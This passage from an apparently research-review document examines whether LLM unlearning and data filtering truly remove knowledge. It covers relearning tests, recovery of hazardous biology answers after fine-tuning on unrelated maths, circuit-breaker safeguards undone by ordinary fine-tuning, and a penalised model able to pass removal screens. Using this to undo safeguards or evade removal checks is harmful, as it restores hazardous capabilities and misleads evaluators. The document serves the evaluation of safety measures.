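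They did the same for four other cities. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked directly which city a number stood for, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. In another task, the models learned from individual coin tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models often misstated the bias, but the probabilities they gave were enough for the researchers to identify which coin the model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

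Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought models at the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. Their training examples were unusually helpful, because thousands of them pointed to the same answer under the same label. In an ordinary corpus, the hints would be scattered among unrelated documents.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which chatbot had produced a piece of text. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not, and even GPT-4o failed with some of the chatbots' behaviours. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could call themselves risk-takers after training only on risky choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that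 another model began to act as if it were living in the 19th century after learning to use bird names from that period. These last two results concern general behaviour, so they are weaker evidence that a model could reconstruct a particular missing fact.

Written reasoning makes it easier for models to combine facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models trained to reason before answering could combine separate facts from their training data to reach conclusions the data never stated. They could also do this with data unlike the examples used to teach the reasoning, but they still had trouble with simple reversals.

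### How reliable long derivations are

One reply to the premise-removal argument is that a model may be too unreliable to carry out most of the derivations that are possible in principle. If so, a developer could measure how many steps the model can reliably complete and block only derivations of that length or shorter.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made such measurements with reasoning switched off. They asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and used only those for which the model knew every separate fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the two-step questions correctly, but no more than 12% of those with four or more steps. If each extra step had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the best of these models would still have answered about 26% of the four-step questions correctly.

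Other recent work also finds that models struggle to combine facts without writing anything down:

- In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model completed at least 99% of one-step sentences about birth years. On a two-step version, only the largest models tested, with eight billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of the others did little better than guessing.
- Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that standard models could answer almost no two-step questions if the linking entity had not appeared in any two-step training example.
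- *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes evidence that a model can retrieve the linking entity internally and then fail to use it in its later layers.

The limits measured without written reasoning are a poor guide to what a model can do when it reasons in writing, because it can then state a director's name before recalling that director's birth year. A developer would have to repeat the measurements with reasoning switched on, and again for each more capable model.

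Several unreliable derivations can also give a user a good chance of getting the answer. If five independent derivations each succeed 12% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%. A user who tried all five would still need to recognise the right answer, but for many facts that is easier than finding it.

### Removing a record and removing a capability

Inference from other facts is least of a problem for isolated records. A private person's phone number rarely follows from anything else, so deleting every copy may be enough. The Boardwalk gig is harder to remove because other people wrote about the same evening, and the model may be able to work out the details from their accounts.

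A capability draws on many facts, so developers have no single fact to remove. Suppose a developer wanted to stop a model from working out when old street photographs were taken. The model might do this from its knowledge of cars, clothes, shop names and street lamps, all of which has many other uses. Developers face the same difficulty when they want to remove a hazardous subject but keep the general science it depends on.

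Yoon and colleagues discuss a case in which a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. Removing the influence of that data means stopping the model from repeating the solutions in the data and also undoing any general improvement in mathematics that a model retrained without the data would lack.

That standard suits a dispute over data, but it gives little protection against a hazardous capability that a retrained model could rebuild from harmless textbooks. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggests that rebuilding knowledge of a subject can be hard, since token filtering left their largest model far worse at predicting medical text. But predicting text doesn't test what a model can work out when it has time to reason.

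### Whether an inventory would include derivable knowledge

Evaluators can detect a derivable fact by asking the model for it and letting the model think. A correct answer does not show whether the model stored the fact or derived it, so Calderon and colleagues have a separate profile for facts that a model infers without having encoded them. In their tests on Wikipedia facts, models could work out only a small share of the facts they had not encoded, so most of those facts were not easy to derive. Even a small share could matter if it included the facts a developer most wanted to remove.

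A crawl is better at collecting premises than conclusions, but a program can derive conclusions by applying rules to the results. In the first GPTKB, for instance, most statements naming someone's spouse have no matching statement in the other direction. Since marriage works both ways, a rule that reverses each statement could add at most about 310,000 entries, though it would also copy every error in the statements it reverses.

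Derivations with missing premises are harder to find. When Wang and colleagues searched for chains using only the models' replies, they found 828 valid chains for Gemma and 2,218 for Qwen. Adding names that the J-lens read from the models' hidden states raised these numbers to 1,376 and 2,618. A network of facts from the Harry Potter books, limited to those each model knew, contained 2,794 chains for Gemma and 3,197 for Qwen. An inventory based only on Gemma's replies would therefore have missed many of the ways Gemma could reach the targets.

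Self-report is likely to omit facts the model could derive. CONFS includes an instruction not to speculate, which helps keep made-up facts off the list but also discourages inference. A tester could ask separately what the model can conclude from the facts it has listed, and label those answers as inferences so that they don't go straight into a forget set.

A probe may detect a conclusion that the model reaches within its layers while reading the question. It would probably miss one that takes several written steps, because the hidden states for the question do not yet contain the result. The tester could run the probe again after the model has reasoned, but by then the answer may already appear in the text. Probes may be more useful for finding premises, including entities that link one fact to another and that the model retrieves but does not use.

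A derived fact is also hard to trace to the training data. A search for documents that identify City 50337 as Paris would find nothing, and nothing in a table of distances would trigger a filter. An influence method might rank the distances highly as a group, but removing any one of the roughly 5,000 examples would hardly change the model's answer.

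## Checking a removal claim by further training

Suppose a developer has used unlearning to try to remove the first venues of 100 bands from a model, and the model no longer names any of them. To check whether the knowledge is gone, a tester could retrain the model on 80 of the venues and then ask about the other 20. Learning where 80 bands first played doesn't teach a model where the other 20 did, so if it now gets most of those right, it had probably stored the answers all along. Testing it on the same venues used for retraining would prove little, because it could have learned them afresh.

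Retraining a model on some facts about a subject can bring back others that the tester never supplied. This happens because many unlearning methods seem to teach the model to avoid the whole subject, and further training can undo that avoidance.

### Retraining on some facts and scoring others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed this test and gave "removed" an exact meaning. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a second model whose training data said 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, nobody should be able to tell from the parameters which of the two models they have. In symbols,

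I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) stands for the parameters after unlearning, and I is the mutual information between them. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, but high accuracy on held-out facts is evidence that it is above zero.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. Three of their question sets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, subjects from the MMLU exam, and WMDP questions with overlapping items taken out. The fourth set gave random birthdays to invented people, and the researchers taught it to the model by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and scored it on the fifth. Their main measure is

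recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. These models had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the set of years, RMU left the held-out facts recoverable even at a strength that cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

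The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scored 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%. After the earlier correction for guessing, the models would know 60% and 48.8% of the answers, a ratio of 81%.

To check that the retraining didn't teach the held-out answers, Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and choosing the best of many runs probably accounts for some of the difference. The other three sets have no such control, because there is no Llama model trained without text about the 20th century.

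The researchers also built a model that was certain to still contain the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that unlearning has left in place.

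A low score after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also requires facts that don't help predict one another, so it is hard to apply to a capability such as programming.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods, and guessing alone would produce at least 25%. Deeb and Roger conclude that experiments with fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The same caution applies to TOFU.

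### Later recovery results

Further training is now a common check on unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across six methods and three models, unlearning tended either to leave knowledge recoverable or to damage general ability.

Training on an unrelated subject can bring knowledge back. In tests in August 2026, the six unlearned Llama-3-8B models mentioned earlier were trained on school mathematics problems. The RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. The NPO model's rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, although it wrote incoherent text when it had to answer in its own words.

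One of the other models shows why a tester should also track general ability. It had been unlearned using gradient ascent with training on retained text. Further training on mathematics raised its biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but also raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had apparently damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the mathematics training repaired some of that damage. The rise in its biology score is therefore poor evidence of hidden biology knowledge.

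Some newer methods resist further training better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a test in which a model unlearned five topics and was then trained further on two of them. On 60 questions about the other three, it gave 3 right answers after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. When the extra training covered 10 of the 20 questions on a single topic, the model answered one of the remaining 10 correctly. These few right answers could be traces of old knowledge or good guesses. Comparing the results with those of a model that had never learned the facts would help to show which.

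### Telling recovery from fresh learning

A reference model can serve as a comparison if it receives the same further training. Suppose an unlearned model scores 50% on held-out questions after 500 steps. If the reference model scores 48%, the training probably taught both models something useful, and there is little sign of hidden knowledge. If the reference model scores 25%, the unlearned model probably kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

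*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison with a much simpler kind of model, which represents a network of facts as vectors. It gives the unlearned model and a retrained model the same update, which contains none of the forgotten facts. Recovery grows as training continues, so evaluators usually report the worst result across training steps and learning rates.

Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to training. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues took a model with a capability and trained it to match the behaviour of a model that had never had it. With further training, the first model still regained the capability faster than the second learned it, so its parameters had evidently kept something that no longer showed in its answers.

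When training a reference model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a version saved before the material entered the training data, or a retraining study on a smaller model. If the developer added the material during fine-tuning, repeating only the fine-tuning, with that material left out, may be enough. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to state what a substitute does and doesn't represent. An early saved version, for example, also lacks everything else the model learned later.

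### How filtered language models respond

Models trained on filtered data are useful here because they show how much training a model needs to learn the material when it never saw most of it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific text from the domain the filter targeted. They report substantial resistance over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning-style methods they compared could withstand. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that up to this much training restores the lost performance.

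Because the new text covers the subject of the test questions, the score could rise simply because the model learned from that text. The experiment therefore measures how long a filter's protection lasts, not whether the model already held hidden facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores in the restricted domain did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles hidden states on unwanted text much as RMU does, quickly lost their protection. An organisation that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard accidentally.

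Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. Filtering may therefore give limited protection when a model can search the web, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, someone with the same search tool could find the documents without the model. They also suggest that a company could use this result by filtering its model and giving the missing documents only to trusted users.

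A model can also be slower to learn than one that never saw the material. *DETER* tests this by filtering medical documents out of the training data and running a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents once every 50 training steps. It then counts how many tokens of medical text each model needs in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters.

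| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Even the largest figure is a small fraction of the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. Much of the difference is probably due to the measures used. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical abstracts, which alone makes the text easier to predict, whereas answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. In a longer run, the model trained with gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but by the end it scored the same as the one trained with token filtering.

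The last row also shows that slow relearning does not prove that a model is free of the material's influence. That model's training used the medical documents throughout, though only to make it worse at predicting them, and the result differs greatly from a model that never encountered them. It would easily pass a test that only requires it to relearn no faster than a reference model, even though it doesn't match the reference. Deeb and Roger also object to using relearning speed as a test, because some methods aim specifically to slow fine-tuning. They tried their own test on one such method and, after an extensive search over training settings, recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

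### Biological sequence models

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that process DNA or protein sequences rather than text. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left out certain data for safety. They scored the model by how well its predictions correlated with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

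Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states reached 0.151 to 0.159. Both results are close to those of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered its training data in this way. Wei and colleagues infer that Evo 2 had already encoded relevant knowledge despite the missing data.

The study's own control suggests a more modest conclusion. It trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with no training on such sequences. Evo 2's best result was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. The probe on Llama therefore reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score, presumably because the probe itself learned from thousands of labelled measurements. The remaining third is better evidence of what Evo 2 had encoded, but it could have come from general biology in the data the developers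 kept.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on some groups of sequences and scored it on others. Performance returned quickly when the held-out group was closely related to the training groups. With more distant groups, perplexity fell by about 20% in one test and did not fall significantly in the other. Close relatives are a poor test of hidden knowledge because the model could have learned what it needed from similar sequences in the new data.

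Neither comparison shows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, because ESM 2 is a different kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues, who make this criticism of another study of Evo 2, avoided the problem by training their own protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on both filtered and unfiltered data. At the largest size, the filter lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on the restricted material and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored nearly all the lost performance at every size, although larger models needed more of it.

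In one experiment, the conclusion depends on which reference score is used. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements that the filter allowed raised its correlation on restricted material from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning, which scored about 0.26. But the same fine-tuning also raised the unfiltered model's score to about 0.31, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth. Most of the apparent recovery was improvement that any such model would have made.

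### Restoring the model that would have existed

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used reference models to evaluate tests of whether knowledge has been removed. They took nine models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and taught each one invented facts, some to forget later and some to keep. If there had been no facts to keep, a developer could have removed the others perfectly by going back to the model from before this training. The reference models received the same training without the facts to forget. Five runs of each model gave 45 cases, in which the researchers produced 820 unlearned models by various methods.

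Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model's predictions match the reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung tested the models that looked adequate by this standard on new wordings of the same facts. The models' loss was 2.82 nats (units of log probability) lower than if they had never learned the facts, which means the right answer was about 17 times as probable. They had kept much of the knowledge despite matching the reference on the familiar wordings. This pattern also fits the gap Peleg and colleagues found between direct and reversed questions.

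Results vary between retraining runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference from scratch, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 in the most variable family. We can't reasonably expect an unlearned model to match a reference more closely than two references match each other.

Yang and Yeung also developed a screen that needs no reference model. It uses the original model, from before it was trained on the invented facts, and a set of control facts that no model has learned. For each fact, the screen measures the difference between the candidate's loss on new wordings and the original model's. If the supposedly forgotten facts are significantly easier for the candidate than the control facts by this measure, the candidate has kept some knowledge of them and the screen rejects it.

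With too few control facts, the test cannot reject any candidate. Each case had four forgotten facts. With four control facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank lowest, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Because up to 20 candidates were tested at once, rejecting one required a *p*-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so no candidate could have failed, however much knowledge it retained. With 16 control facts, there are 4,845 combinations, enough for *p*-values below that threshold, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Passing was still weak evidence of success, since only 28% of the remaining 322 were close enough to ignorance for the difference to fall within the noise of retraining.

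To see how far they could trust the screen, Yang and Yeung gave it models whose knowledge they already knew.

| Model | Still has the facts? | Rejected by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Model before unlearning | Yes | 45 of 45 |
| Reference model | No | 1 of 45 |
| System that passes questions about forgotten subjects to the original model | Yes | 35 of 45 |
| Model with a fixed penalty on the forgotten answers | Yes | 17 of 45 |

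Additional checks on the penalised model's outputs caught more cases, but the model still passed every check in 12 of the 45. It kept its knowledge throughout, which a recovery test would have exposed because the model relearns the facts at once. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their screen to models not designed to evade it.

They also tried to certify good unlearning with fixed limits on the damage to other knowledge and on how well a model returned to its earlier state after relearning the facts. The reference model met all the requirements in only one of the 45 cases, so the limits were useless. When they set the limits relative to the reference, 38 of the 820 candidates passed, but 29 of these came from the family with the noisiest retraining, which had the loosest limits.

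Better statistics also can't remove one limit of certification without a reference: the tester may be unable to tell from the available measurements whether a model retrained on the remaining documents could guess the forgotten fact. Radić and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two corpora produce the same model. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, reliable selection without a reference is possible only if the tester can work out from those measurements how much the reference would forget.

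TOFU is an example of this failure. The retrained reference can infer much from the style of the other answers, so its loss on the forgotten authors is only about 0.5 to 2 nats, while unfamiliar questions give a loss of around 8. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs and would presumably reject a perfectly unlearned model too.

### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

Researchers disagree about what to call a method that fails these tests but reliably stops a model from giving an answer. Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for matching a retrained model and would name other methods by what they do. They would class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, replacing one answer with another as editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal.

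They mainly argue that the shared name lets researchers claim one thing and measure another. If a benchmark only counts correct answers, a model that refuses every question about the forget set gets a perfect forgetting score. A retrained model would still get some of those questions right, by inference or from other documents, so the perfect score suggests that the two models differ.

One objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard can be worth naming even when it is hard to meet, and that researchers who can't test whether they meet it should make a weaker claim. One proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier has its own standard of evidence.

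Researchers seem unlikely to agree on the meaning of "unlearning" for now. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word for the removal of a whole concept, and use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call unlearning. A reader who sees "unlearning" in a paper or a company's report therefore has to check whether the claim is based on a comparison with a retrained model, a set of questions, or neither.

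Suppression can be enough when users can't alter the model and the only danger is that they will see the answer. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be all that safety requires, but they add that developers tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks because it is difficult to measure directly. Suppression is much harder to justify once a developer publishes the parameters or lets customers fine-tune the model, since even training on harmless text can undo the effects of some methods. It is also the wrong remedy in a dispute over unauthorised training data, where the complaint is that the model benefited from the data at all.

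The stricter standard can be the less useful one for someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her address, because a model that has perfectly unlearned one page may still give out the address if it was also trained on another page containing it. The developer would also need to find that other page or suppress the answer.
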